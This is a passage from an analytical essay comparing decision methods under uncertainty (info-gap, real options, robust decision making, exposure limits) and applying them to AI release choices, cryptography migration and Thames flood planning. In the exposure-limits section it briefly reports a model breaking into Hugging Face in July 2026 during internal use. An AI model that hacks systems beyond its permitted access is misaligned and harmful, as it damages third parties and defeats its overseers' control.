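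Ordinary maximin also has a serious weakness, because somebody must decide which possibilities to include. If p and m can take any value from 0 to 100%, both kinds of release could lose 300 and withholding the model loses nothing, so the rule would forbid releasing any model, however safe it looked. Ben-Haim similarly warns that a worst case limited only by the laws of science can be too conservative to be useful. Sniedovich also calls Wald's rule extremely conservative, but he would examine the full range of possibilities instead of only those near one estimate.

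The dispute continued long after the main arguments were clear. In *Review 2-2022*, Sniedovich complained that Ben-Haim's chapter in a 2019 book on decisions under deep uncertainty still didn't acknowledge the radius of stability or address his criticisms. He has a good case on the history. But a developer can use an old method as easily as a new one, so the maximin proof matters much less for a release decision than info-gap's dependence on the estimate.

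### An intermediate assessment

The philosopher of science Jan Sprenger thinks the method has value despite this dependence. In his 2012 paper, he argues that it improves on choosing the option with the highest expected value calculated from uncertain numbers. It lets scientists start from their best model and see how much error a decision can withstand. But he agrees with Sniedovich that the analysis is local and would be inadequate if the first estimate were grossly mistaken. When several credible models exist, he thinks a cautious policy should hold up across them.

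An earlier draft of the paper also warned that the choice of how to measure error could affect the answer, and that writers on the method often ignored this choice. Sniedovich quotes the passage in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011). He accepts there that a local analysis is appropriate for small errors around a reliable value, but he objects to using it when the value may be a wild guess.

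Sprenger's position is the most convincing of the three. The method is sound for beams and other measured systems. It also improves on a single expected value when only one number is in doubt, because the analyst can then state the highest danger that each choice tolerates. When several numbers are guesses, a single robustness figure hides too much, because it depends on the starting estimates and on how the analyst measures errors, and there may be little evidence for either.

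Developers can keep most of the benefit by dropping the single figure and reporting the conditions under which each choice fails. If the developer requires 60, releasing now is acceptable when p is at most 10%. The limit for a limited release depends on the trial:

| Chance that the trial misses a danger | Highest acceptable p for a limited release |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 20% | 16% |
| 50% | 10.3% |
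| 80% | 7.6% |
| 100% | 6.5% |

A limited release therefore tolerates more danger than an immediate one if the trial misses fewer than about 53% of dangers. This comparison doesn't need a best estimate of p or m, or a common scale for their errors. The engineers who put the miss rate at 8% and 13% would now agree that a limited release tolerates more danger. They would still have to defend the assumed loss of 300 and their belief that the trial catches at least half of the dangers.

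## The case for fixed limits on exposure

Engineers who disagree about how many dangers a trial will catch may still agree to keep it small. Advocates recommend exposure limits when a loss could be ruinous and nobody knows how likely it is.

### Ruin and the precautionary principle

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who studies extreme events, made one of the best-known arguments for this kind of caution with Read and colleagues in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014). They argue that if people suspect an action of causing severe harm to the public, nobody should take it until scientists are nearly certain it is safe, and that the burden of proof falls on those who want to act.

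They confine this rule to ruin, meaning a loss from which a whole system can't recover. Small risks of ruin add up when people keep taking them. If each new project carries an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of ruin, the chance of ruin is about 10% after 1,000 projects and 63% after 10,000. Someone who judged each project separately might approve them all.

This arithmetic holds only if the risk per project stays the same. If people halve the risk with each project, the total never exceeds 2 in 10,000, however many projects follow. Repeated risk-taking therefore doesn't make ruin certain if people make each step safer quickly enough.

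Taleb and colleagues also use the argument from infinite loss, in which ruin counts as infinite because it lasts forever. This is the weakest part of their case, because if refusing a technology also carries some chance of ruin, the expected loss is infinite either way and the calculation gives no reason to prefer one option. When supporters of genetically modified crops warn that there will be famine without them, Taleb and colleagues compare this to urging people to escape poverty by playing Russian roulette. That is a fair reply if, as they believe, there are safer ways to prevent famine, but not every danger has a safer remedy.

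Their distinction between local and spreading harm is more useful. They would judge small amounts of nuclear power by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because an accident would affect a limited area. They would severely restrict genetically modified crops, because the plants can spread and crossbreed with wild ones. Analysts can often tell from how a system is connected whether harm could spread through it. In their words, this approach "relies on probability theory without computing probabilities". They recommend barriers that keep failures local, so people can keep experimenting and learn from their mistakes.

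People can also disagree about whether harm would spread. Taleb and colleagues criticize the US Food and Drug Administration for treating existing knowledge as enough to assure the safety of genetically modified crops. An exposure limit may therefore replace an argument about how likely harm is with one about the connections that could spread it, which is an improvement only if those connections are easier to check than the probability.

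### Forecasts of extreme events

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, argue that forecasting the average is pointless for some kinds of disaster. They are concerned with fat-tailed variables, for which a few extreme events can account for most of the total. Among large events, the chance of one at least as big as x is roughly

P(X ≥ x) = Cx<sup>−α</sup>,

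where C is a constant and a smaller α means a fatter tail. If α is 1, pandemics at least ten times as deadly are a tenth as frequent. Those that kill thousands, tens of thousands and hundreds of thousands then each add the same amount to the average, which keeps growing as larger ones are included. If α is below 1, the larger pandemics add even more.

Cirillo and Taleb estimated from 72 historical pandemics that the tail exponent α is less than 1. The size of the human population limits the real death toll, but forecasters can still learn little about future averages from past ones. Even if α were about 1.13, a forecaster would need 10<sup>14</sup> observations to estimate the average as reliably as they could from 30 observations of a bell-shaped distribution.

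Exponential growth makes forecasting even harder. An outbreak that grows by 10% a day becomes about 300 times larger in 60 days, while one that grows by 12% becomes about 900 times larger, so an error of two percentage points in the growth rate can change the forecast threefold. Taleb and colleagues conclude that governments should contain outbreaks early, while containment is cheap, instead of waiting for better data. A real-options analyst could also support early containment because it gives governments time to learn about the disease.

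Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, share this low opinion of pandemic forecasts. They cite a prediction of 3,100 to 65,000 swine flu deaths in the UK, where 457 people died. But they call Taleb's attack on single-number forecasts a strawman, because serious modellers estimate a range of outcomes. They also argue that there is no single worst case. A government could prepare for an event with a 0.1% chance or a 0.001% chance, and it would still have to decide how much to give up for that protection.

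Precautions can also cause deaths. Ioannidis and colleagues cite an estimate that prolonged lockdowns could cause 1.4 million extra tuberculosis deaths between 2020 and 2025. They accept drastic measures at the start of an outbreak, when little is known, but want governments to reconsider them as evidence arrives.

In *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, the statistician Gelman (2020) agreed with Taleb that single-number forecasts are nearly useless, but added that forecasting the whole range of outcomes is "really hard". Gelman also noted that Ioannidis himself estimated in April 2020 that COVID-19 would kill fewer than 40,000 Americans that season, an estimate that proved far too low.

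Taleb argues more convincingly against planning for averages, and Ioannidis argues more convincingly for weighing a precaution's benefits against its burdens. Both discuss the Netherlands, which builds its sea defences for extreme floods instead of average sea levels. Ioannidis and colleagues approve because the walls are worth their cost, but they compare a prolonged total lockdown to abandoning the country. Precaution can still require a forecast, since engineers who design a wall for a flood expected once in 10,000 years have to estimate how high that flood would be.

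### Limits on radiation and hazardous chemicals

Employers can apply radiation limits day to day without forecasting accidents. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most national regulators draw on, recommends that workers receive no more than 20 millisieverts a year, averaged over five years, and no more than 50 in any one year. Workers wear badges that record their dose, and a manager can move anyone who nears the limit to other work.

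The commission based the limit on evidence about harm, especially decades of cancer records from survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan. In 1990, after newer evidence had raised its estimates of the risk, it lowered the limit from 50 to 20 millisieverts a year. It put workers' added risk of fatal cancer at about 4% per 1,000 millisieverts, so fifty years at the new limit would add about four percentage points to a worker's risk. The commission still had to judge how much added risk was tolerable, because the cancer records could not determine that.

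Regulators of hazardous chemicals set thresholds by weight. Under the European Union's Seveso III Directive, a site holding 10 tonnes of chlorine needs a policy for preventing major accidents, and one holding 25 tonnes must also write a safety report. The threshold for methyl isocyanate, which killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, is 0.15 tonnes. The thresholds reflect evidence about harm, since they are lower for more dangerous substances. They trigger duties but don't cap how much a site can hold. Inspectors can use tank sizes and delivery records to check whether a site has reached a threshold.

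The US Environmental Protection Agency also requires many chemical sites to calculate a worst-case release. For a toxic gas, the operator must assume that the largest tank empties in ten minutes, however unlikely that is. A company can avoid some duties by keeping its stock just under a threshold, but this may still reduce the danger because a smaller stock can release less.

AI developers have no comparable evidence. Nobody has followed thousands of cases of misuse to learn how harm grows with the number of users or with a model's permissions. A first limit for AI would therefore rest mostly on judgement, and regulators would need to revise it as evidence about harm became available.

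### What a developer could limit

A useful limit is set on a quantity that people can count and can't easily disguise. The table covers five candidates. Limits on computing power are less direct, because they restrict what a developer can train or run, not what a given model can reach.

| What to limit | How well people can measure it | How someone could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | Fairly well, from verified accounts | One account can serve many people through another company's app, and one user can run thousands of copies |
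| Permissions to act | Well for explicit permissions, such as spending money or running code | Several harmless permissions can combine into a dangerous one, and staff may approve requests without reading them |
| Access to critical systems | Partly, from network maps and access records | A model can reach a protected system through a supplier, a software flaw or a stolen password |
| Copies of the weights | Well for official copies, badly for stolen ones | A developer can leave backups out of the count, or train a similar model on the original's answers |
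| Internal use | Well from the company's own logs, but outsiders need access to them | A company can relabel research as testing, or divide it among several teams |

Permissions can set a firm limit on exposure. If 1,000 customers each have an AI agent that can spend at most £500, the agents can't spend more than £500,000 in total, even if all of them fail together. This limit doesn't cover other damage, such as leaked customer records.

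A limit on the number of users is weaker than a limit on what each user can do. When OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest hacking functions to a small group of testers, it reduced the number of people who could misuse them but didn't cap what any one tester could do.

A limit on users also doesn't cover internal use. No customers were using the model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the breach. A strict limit on the model's network access wouldn't have depended on a quick reaction, although it would have needed to withstand a model that was good at hacking.

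Copies of the weights matter because whoever holds one can remove the other limits.

### A loss ceiling of 20

In the release example, suppose a regulator forbids any plan that could lose more than 20. The developer may run the trial, because it would lose at most 15 even if the model is dangerous. A full release would break the rule, because it could lose 300. This is true whether the chance of danger is 50% or 0.01%.

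The limit also forbids the original staged plan, because a trial that misses a danger leads to a full release. The developer must stop when the trial ends, even if nothing has gone wrong. A second trial of the same size could bring the total loss to 30.

Stopping there gives up most of the benefit. Suppose a safe model earns 10 during the trial. The capped plan is then worth

10(1 − p) − 15p = 10 − 25p,

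where p is again the chance of danger. If p is 2% and the trial misses half of all dangers, the capped plan is worth 9.5 and the staged plan about 80. The capped plan has the higher expected value only if the danger is more likely or the possible loss is larger:

| Loss from fully releasing a dangerous model | Chance of danger above which the capped plan is better |
|---|---|
| 300 | About 34% |
| 3,000 | About 4.8% |
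| 30,000 | About 0.5% |

Advocates of the ceiling would answer that nobody knows which row is correct, and that the capped plan can't lose more than 15 in any row. This argument is strong if the harm stays within the trial. If the harm can spread to other people, the trial might also lose 30,000, and the ceiling would forbid the trial as well.

Safeguards could make a full release acceptable by cutting the largest possible loss from 300 to 20. A filter that reliably stopped 95% of harmful requests would be enough if the harm came from many small thefts, since the loss would fall to 15. If one harmful answer could cause the whole loss of 300, the same filter would make that loss less likely but no smaller.

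The regulator could also raise the ceiling, but raising it to 300 after every clean trial would recreate the staged plan, and the developer would again depend on the trial to catch dangers.

### The cost of a limit and the choice of level

A serious objection to fixed limits is that they also apply to safe models, so society forgoes some of the benefits of those models. Defenders of limits can reply that these benefits are delayed rather than lost if developers have a realistic way to earn a higher limit. They can also choose a limit that still allows valuable uses. For example, a model could be allowed to explain medical scans to millions of people but not to change anyone's prescription.

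A limit can also create danger by withholding protection. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, technology companies predicted in an August 2026 letter that AI attacks would grow in number and complexity, but added that AI was already helping defenders fix weaknesses. If only defenders obey a cap, attackers gain an advantage. Regulators can reduce this problem by giving trusted defenders access first, but they must then decide whom to trust, and small organisations may wait longest.

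Critics can also ask why the ceiling should be 20 and not 10 or 50, as Ioannidis and colleagues asked which worst case to prepare for. The exact number matters little in the release example, because any ceiling from 15 up to just under 300 allows the trial and forbids the full release, though a ceiling of 10 forbids both. The level matters more when a developer can expand a little at a time, because no single increase looks decisive and the developer will keep asking for one more. Radiation regulators face the same pressure, but they can use cancer records to defend their limits.

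### The move to post-quantum cryptography

Much of the internet's security depends on mathematical problems that attackers are thought to be unable to solve in practice. Engineers have known for years that a large quantum computer could solve some of them, but not when anyone would build one. Post-quantum cryptography uses different problems, which such a machine should not be able to solve. Organisations are replacing their old systems to reduce what an attack could expose, whenever it comes.

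The danger suddenly looked closer on 2 December 2026, when US agencies announced that AI companies had found problems affecting some cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to new cryptography. An order in June had set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important federal systems and 2035 for the rest.

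Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the US post-quantum standards. The companies had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. They also restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and tightened security around their most capable models.

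The announcements didn't name the weak algorithms, so outsiders had to guess. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that the widely used 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because earlier NSA guidance had already excluded those curves, but thought people could know what to do without settling the question. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts who urged calm also advised businesses to move quickly.

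They could agree because exposure grows while organisations wait. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later. Suppose a company sends the same amount of secret data each month, and an adversary records all of it. After the joint statement, the company will expose about seven more months of data if it finishes its move in June 2027, and about 49 if it finishes at the end of 2030. Finishing early protects 42 months of data, whatever the date of the attack, as long as the data still matters then. It can't protect data the adversary has already recorded.

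This is a good case for limiting exposure without a date, although it still depends on the new algorithms being safer, which isn't certain. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that later research made Anthropic "somewhat less confident" in the long-term security of two of the new US standards. Valsorda found the same research somewhat reassuring, because the companies had looked for flaws in those standards and found only a theoretical one.

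Otto reports that the NSA's guidance put as much emphasis on how easily organisations can replace an algorithm as on how strong the algorithm is. A system that can change algorithms without a long rebuild also limits exposure to the next discovery.

The comparison with frontier AI has an important limit. A bank that replaces its encryption can still offer the same services, so it gives up little beyond the cost of the work. An AI developer that keeps a powerful model in a small trial has no safer model of equal ability to offer instead, so its customers have to do without that ability.

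## How much forecasting each method still needs

A developer can obey a loss ceiling of 20 without estimating how likely the danger is, but somebody still has to know that the trial can't lose more than 15. The other methods also remove some forecasts and keep others. *Agreeing on Robust Decisions* (Kalra, Hallegatte et al., 2014), a World Bank paper, sorts decision methods by what people have to agree on first. With "agree-on-assumptions" methods, people settle what the future will probably be like and then compare plans. With "agree-on-decisions" methods, they test the plans under many different assumptions and try to agree only on what to do.

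Kalra and colleagues class real-options analysis as a method that starts from agreed assumptions and info-gap analysis as one that doesn't. Info-gap analysis only partly fits that second group. Two engineers who put the trial's miss rate at 8% and 13% reached opposite info-gap recommendations, so they would have had to agree on a miss rate to get the same one. Robust decision making fits the group better because it needs no single starting estimate.

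### Robust decision making

Analysts at RAND developed robust decision making around 2000. Analysts who use it simulate each plan in many possible futures, find the conditions under which it fails, and revise it. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the aim as improving decisions rather than predictions.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) illustrates the steps with a study by Robalino and Lempert, who asked whether governments should add subsidies for clean technology to a carbon tax. Analysts first specify the goals, the plans, the uncertain quantities and a model that connects them. Robalino and Lempert simulated an economy in which energy users choose between technologies and learn from one another. The model had 30 uncertain inputs, too many to try in every combination, so they used a search program to pick 1,611 widely differing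 futures.

The analysts then run every plan in every future. Robalino and Lempert scored each plan by its regret, which is the gap between its result and that of the best plan in the same future. The analysts then look for what the bad results have in common. In this study five inputs mattered most, including how quickly clean technology becomes cheaper as more people adopt it. A tax alone did best if new technology spread easily or climate change did little damage. In other futures the combination of tax and subsidy did better, and its regret was small even in the futures where the tax alone did best.

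Finally, the analysts look for futures that would overturn their conclusion. Robalino and Lempert searched the inputs they had not yet varied and found none. When analysts do find such a future, they change the plan, often by adding a trigger (an observed value that obliges someone to act), and start again.

Analysts can reintroduce probabilities at the end of the process. Robalino and Lempert also did a break-even calculation with two probabilities instead of one, mapping how likely serious climate damage and slow-spreading technology would have to be for the combination to perform best.

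### The release decision in 50 futures

A small version of this method can be applied to the release example. The chance of danger is 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%, and the trial misses none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the dangers. The full release of a dangerous model loses 300 or 3,000. These values combine into 50 futures, and the developer wants an expected value of at least 60.

Releasing now meets that requirement in 25 futures, and starting with a limited release meets it in 28. In all 22 futures where the limited release fails to meet it, the trial misses at least a quarter of dangers, and 16 of the 22 have the larger loss. The developer should therefore try to improve detection. Suppose it adds a second check after the trial that catches four-fifths of the dangers the trial missed. The extra delay lowers the value of a safe model from 85 to 80.

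| Plan | Successes in all 50 futures | Successes in the 40 futures with an imperfect trial |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 25 | 20 |
| Limited release, then full release | 28 | 18 |
| Limited release, second check, then full release | 36 | 26 |
| Limited release only | 0 | 0 |

The last column leaves out the ten futures with a perfect trial, since no real trial is perfect. This change alone puts releasing now ahead of an ordinary limited release. The plan with a second check leads in both columns, which is a better reason to choose it than either total. The results depend even more on the developer's requirement than on which futures are included. If the developer requires only an expected value of at least 0, stopping after the trial succeeds in all 50 futures.

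Counting futures also reintroduces probabilities. A developer that prefers one plan because it works in 36 futures instead of 28 is treating the 50 futures as equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad consider the reply that analysts could count sets of probabilities instead. If no single set is the correct one, a count of them isn't itself a probability. But they find the objection harder to escape when analysts count futures, because exactly one future will happen. They are right about the totals, but the list of conditions in which a plan fails avoids this problem because it gives no weight to any future.

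Mogensen and Thorstad find a reason to count the futures in which a plan is good enough rather than those in which it is best. They compare the choice to an election. If 60% of voters prefer a combined climate policy and 40% prefer a tax, the combined policy wins. If someone adds a second version of the combined policy, its supporters may split evenly, with 30% for each, and the tax wins. Letting people vote for every policy they find acceptable avoids this. A developer comparing five similar versions of a limited release has the same problem if it counts only the futures in which each version is best.

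### Inputs and verdicts

The next table lists what each method needs. In the last row, the estimated chance of danger is 2%, the trial misses half of all dangers, a dangerous full release loses 300, and the developer requires 60. The robust decision making column uses the 50 futures instead, and the exposure limit is a loss ceiling of 20.

| Input | Capability threshold | Real options | Info-gap | Robust decision making | Exposure limit |
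|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | Only for a ceiling on risk | Which side of break-even | No odds for the errors | Not at the start | No |
| Best estimate | Of the model's ability | Of gains and losses | Of each uncertain number | No | No |
| Range of futures | No | No | No outer limit | Yes | No |
| Worst loss | Roughly, to define severe harm | Yes | Yes | A range | Yes |
| Minimum requirement | The threshold | No | Yes | Usually | The ceiling |
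| Rate of learning | Whether safeguards will be ready | Chance that the trial catches a danger | An estimate of that chance | A range for that chance | Only for raising the ceiling |
| Verdict | Release now if tests find no dangerous ability | Release now | Release now | Limited release, then a second check | Run the trial, then stop |

Much of the disagreement in the last row comes from the inputs. If the loss is 3,000 and the second check is available to everyone, releasing now is worth 38, an ordinary limited release about 53, and a limited release with a second check about 72. A real-options analyst would choose the second check because it has the highest value, and an info-gap analyst would choose it because no other plan reaches 60. Both would agree with the robust decision making analyst.

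The exposure limit would still forbid that plan, because a danger that escaped both checks could cause a loss of 3,000. This disagreement is about the method itself. The other three analysts accept a small chance of a very large loss if the average outcome is good enough, and the exposure limit doesn't allow that.

### Comparisons on climate policy

In *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012) kept one model and changed the decision rule. They took a standard economic model of climate change and added the possibility that warming shuts down a major system of Atlantic Ocean currents. They used 11 values each for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, the trend in emissions per unit of output, and the damage from a shutdown. The currents could also be either vulnerable to warming or not, which gave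 11 × 11 × 11 × 2 = 2,662 futures. They treated these futures as equally likely.

A planner who maximizes the average result over all these futures would cut emissions by about 15% in 2015 and 40% in 2100. A planner who looks only at the worst 1% of results would cut them by more than 20% in 2015 and about 80% in 2100. McInerney and colleagues also tried two compromises, one that gives extra weight to the worst 1% and one that sets a minimum for them. When the two rules protected the worst cases equally well, they led to almost identical emissions cuts, so the choice of rule mattered much less than how strongly it guarded against bad outcomes.

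One study avoided using the single worst future because it kept getting worse as more futures were sampled. Anyone who sets an exposure limit has the same problem if the possible loss has no clear upper bound. Averaging the worst 1% of futures gives a stable figure but requires probabilities, so a method called "robust" may still need them.

McInerney and colleagues also let the planner discover in 2075 whether the currents were vulnerable. This changed little for the planner who maximized the average, since the currents had hardly affected that policy. It also changed little for the planner who looked only at the worst 1%, who would make deep cuts either way. The evidence was useful mainly to a planner between these extremes, who would cut faster after bad news and more slowly after good news. The researchers also had to assume when the evidence would arrive, and a developer running a trial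 would have to forecast this too.

Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012), a team that included all three of these researchers, compared two of the methods directly in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*. They applied info-gap analysis and robust decision making to paths for greenhouse-gas emissions, again with an uncertain threshold and a chance to learn about it. The two methods gave similar but not identical recommendations. Both represent uncertainty as a set of plausible futures and favour plans that do well across them. Hall and colleagues found that they differ in the order of their steps, in how they treat gains and losses, and in how they handle imprecise probabilities. Info-gap analysis starts from an estimate and measures favourable surprises separately, while robust decision making starts from a plan and can test it against several rival sets of probabilities.

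The similar recommendations only modestly support either method, because both analyses dealt with the same policies and uncertainties. Sniedovich raises a practical objection in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*. A 2011 draft of the comparison covered four strategies and 2,662 combinations of values, or only 10,648 results. A computer can check all of them, so he saw no need for an analysis that starts from one estimate. He was also surprised to read in the draft that neither method strictly ranks the options, since info-gap writers had long recommended choosing the most robust one.

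### Comparisons on water supply

Studies of water supply found larger differences. *Comparison of Robust Optimization and Info-Gap Methods for Water Resource Management* (Roach, Kapelan and colleagues; later corrected by the journal) reports that info-gap analysis and robust decision making led to different best plans when Matrosov and colleagues compared them in 2013.

Roach and colleagues compared info-gap analysis with robust optimization, in which a program generates plans and keeps improving the best ones. Like robust decision making, their version of robust optimization scored each plan over the whole range of futures. They planned 50 years of water supply for part of Sussex in southern England, combining 72 sequences of river flow with four projections of demand to make 288 futures. A plan succeeded in a future if its shortages were no worse than those the existing system would have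 had over the previous 50 years.

The info-gap plans cost more than the optimization program's plans at every level of robustness. For the info-gap analysis, Roach and colleagues ranked the futures by severity, started from one in the middle, and moved to neighbouring futures until the plan failed. Some futures had a fairly mild shortage that came early, before new supplies were ready. A cheap plan could fail in one of these and still cope with a more severe shortage that came later, but the search stopped at the early shortage and did not count the futures beyond it. The info-gap method therefore often favoured an expensive reservoir built at the start, while the optimization program more often chose a cheaper water-recycling scheme and added other sources later.

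In Sussex, moving info-gap's starting point to a milder or more severe future made little difference, especially for plans that worked in more than half of the futures. Info-gap's critics would expect it to matter a great deal. Roach and colleagues warn that the result might not hold in a more complicated case. Still, it suggests that dependence on the first estimate, which can reverse a ranking in the release example, is sometimes harmless in practice.

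### Method or framing

*How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (2015) classifies these methods by how analysts generate plans, sample futures and measure robustness. An analyst can usually change one of these choices without abandoning the method, and such choices explain much of the disagreement. In Sussex, the extra cost came largely from ranking complicated futures on a single scale of severity. An info-gap analysis of smoothly varying quantities might have avoided this problem. The info-gap analysis also used 28,000 random plans, while the optimization program designed its own. Roach and colleagues thought this difference mattered less than they had expected.

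McInerney and colleagues provide the cleanest test, since they held the model and the futures fixed. The decision rule can matter a lot, because the preferred cut for 2100 doubled when the planner looked only at the worst cases. But the choice of rule reflects how much the planner is willing to give up for safety, which no forecast can settle. A developer comparing methods should give each one the same plans, futures and possible losses before attributing different results to the methods themselves.

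### What simulations leave out

A simulation covers only the futures that people put into it, and people tend to choose ranges that are too narrow. Kalra and colleagues describe an annual survey that asks professional economists for a range with a 90% chance of containing the next year's US economic growth. From 1993 to 2010, growth fell outside the range in six of the 18 years, about three times as often as it should have. A developer choosing the highest plausible loss from a new kind of model has much less information than these economists, who were forecasting one familiar number a year ahead.

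Checking futures against history can narrow the range further. Robalino and Lempert kept only futures that matched 50 years of economic data and in which new technology spread no faster than it ever had. That is reasonable for power stations, but a similar rule for AI would have excluded much of the progress of the past two years, and with it the futures in which a preparedness policy most needs to work.

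The people in these simulations also follow the plan. In the carbon study, the government ended each subsidy as soon as the technology had clearly succeeded or failed. Robalino and Lempert did not examine whether later legislatures would do so. In the release example, the developer always withdraws a model when the trial reveals a danger. A real company may get an ambiguous result a week before a rival's launch, and a simulation in which everyone follows the plan can't be used to predict what its managers will do.

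These methods also have no long record of results. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that robust decision making is fairly new and that many of the policies it informs will take decades to play out. The tests they know of examined how decision-makers use and perceive the tools, not whether the decisions turned out well. Likewise, the climate and water comparisons show that methods recommend different plans, but nobody has observed how the rival plans perform under the same real-world conditions.

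### The forecasts that remain

Forecasts of dates are the easiest to give up, although a policy based on thresholds still requires safeguards to be ready when a dangerous model arrives. Real-options analysis and robust decision making can often work with a range of odds instead of precise ones, and an exposure limit needs no odds once someone has set its level. Info-gap analysis removes less of the need for forecasting because it still requires a best estimate.

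No method removes the need to think about which harms are possible. If a team never imagines that its model could break into another company's servers, it won't include that in a decision tree or a simulation. But a cap on something general, such as network access, can block even harms that nobody listed.

All these methods except the fixed cap also depend on evidence arriving before the harm does. In the release example, the risk depends on the share of dangers that the trial misses. A developer can measure part of that share by planting known faults in test models and counting how many the testers find. If they find 18 out of 20, a miss rate of around 10% is a reasonable estimate for faults of that kind. The test provides little information about faults that nobody knows how to plant, so a developer that relies on the trial still has to guess how many of those it misses.

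## What happened when infrastructure planners used these methods

In simulations, planners always act on their triggers, but real planners have to deal with elections, budgets and landowners, and action may be needed long after the people who wrote the plan have retired. Flood defences, water supplies and satellite networks provide some evidence of whether people carry out plans to act later.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

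An adaptive pathway is a series of planned steps, with monitored signs for when to take the next one. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published one for London and the Thames estuary in 2012.

The Thames estuary has 330 kilometres of walls and embankments and nine major barriers and gates. The largest is the Thames Barrier in east London, a row of steel gates that the Environment Agency closes when it expects a tide to come over the walls upstream. Closing it too often leaves too little time for maintenance and holds up ships, so the agency wants to keep the average at or below 50 closures a year. The agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that more tides will require a closure as the sea rises, and that higher walls upstream would let the agency leave the gates open for more of them. Later, the barrier will no longer give enough protection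 against storm tides, and the agency will have to upgrade or replace it.

The planners fixed the height of each new wall but left its construction date open. If the sea rises faster than they expected, the agency builds the same wall sooner. A wrong forecast of the rate is therefore much easier to correct, because only the schedule has to change.

To decide when to move a date, the Environment Agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences, the number of barrier closures, and the people and property at risk. Staff review the indicators every five years and update the whole plan every ten, according to the agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*.

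The Environment Agency has kept to this cycle through several governments, with only small delays. It completed the first review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), and a second in 2021. The updated plan was due in 2022 and came out in April 2023. The next review was due in 2025, and the agency added a summary of it to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) web page on 6 August 2026.

The reviews also changed the plan. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the new dates:

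| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the first raising of defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Time allowed for planning that downstream work | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Finish the first raising of defences upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose what to do about the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen scheme working | 2070 | 2070 |

Assuming that building takes no time, the downstream work could have started as late as 2035 and still met its deadline with five years of planning. With 10 to 15 years of planning, it has to start between 2025 and 2030. The deadline stayed the same, but the agency brought the start forward by up to a decade because it had learned more about its own work.

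### Forecasts inside an adaptive plan

The Environment Agency began to reconsider when to raise the upstream walls although the Thames Barrier had not started closing more often. *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the agency's ten-year monitoring review, found no statistically significant increase in closures. Only eight years since 1982 had more than five, although one of them, 2013–14, had 50. The sea was rising faster, by an average of 3.6 millimetres a year from 1990 to 2018 compared with 1.4 over the whole period since 1911. But the agency expected to raise the walls earlier because it had adopted a higher projection of future sea levels and a higher starting figure for ordinary high tides.

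The planners acted on a revised forecast before any of their limits had been reached. They chose the highest official scenario, a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, because so many people and so much valuable property were at risk, and they planned to test the results against other scenarios. This is a cautious way to use a forecast, and probably the right one for London, but the best-known adaptive pathway still relies on projections several decades long. Its advantage over an ordinary plan is that staff have to revisit those projections on a schedule.

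The indicators can also conflict. The same review found that the agency might be able to raise the downstream walls later than planned if it considered only water levels, because better data had lowered its starting figure for storm tides. The agency kept the 2040 deadline. Setting the dates therefore requires someone to weigh all the evidence rather than rely on one gauge.

### The choice of a new barrier

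The Environment Agency has yet to make the most expensive decision, which is what to do about the barrier. It has seven options, from upgrading the present barrier to building another further downstream with locks for ships. In 2012 it favoured two of them, but by 2023 the options had moved closer together in costs and benefits, so it kept all seven open. Its *What needs to be done across the estuary (outcomes)* commits the agency to a roadmap for the decision by 2025, a review of the options by 2030 and a choice by 2040.

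Keeping several options open restricts development in an estuary where demand for land is very high. Until the agency chooses, it needs rights to land for every option. It has marked out areas of interest of four square kilometres in Long Reach and seven in Gravesend Reach. Developers who want to build there have to wait or work around a barrier that may never be built.

In August 2026, officials told the *Financial Times* that the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 instead of 2070. Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, reports that they put the cost at £20 billion or more, at least twice the earlier public estimates, and that construction could take up to 30 years. If construction takes 30 years, the agency should have chosen a replacement by 2020 to have it ready by 2050, and must choose by 2030 to have it ready by 2060. Even if construction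 took only 20 years, a choice in 2040 would be too late for 2050.

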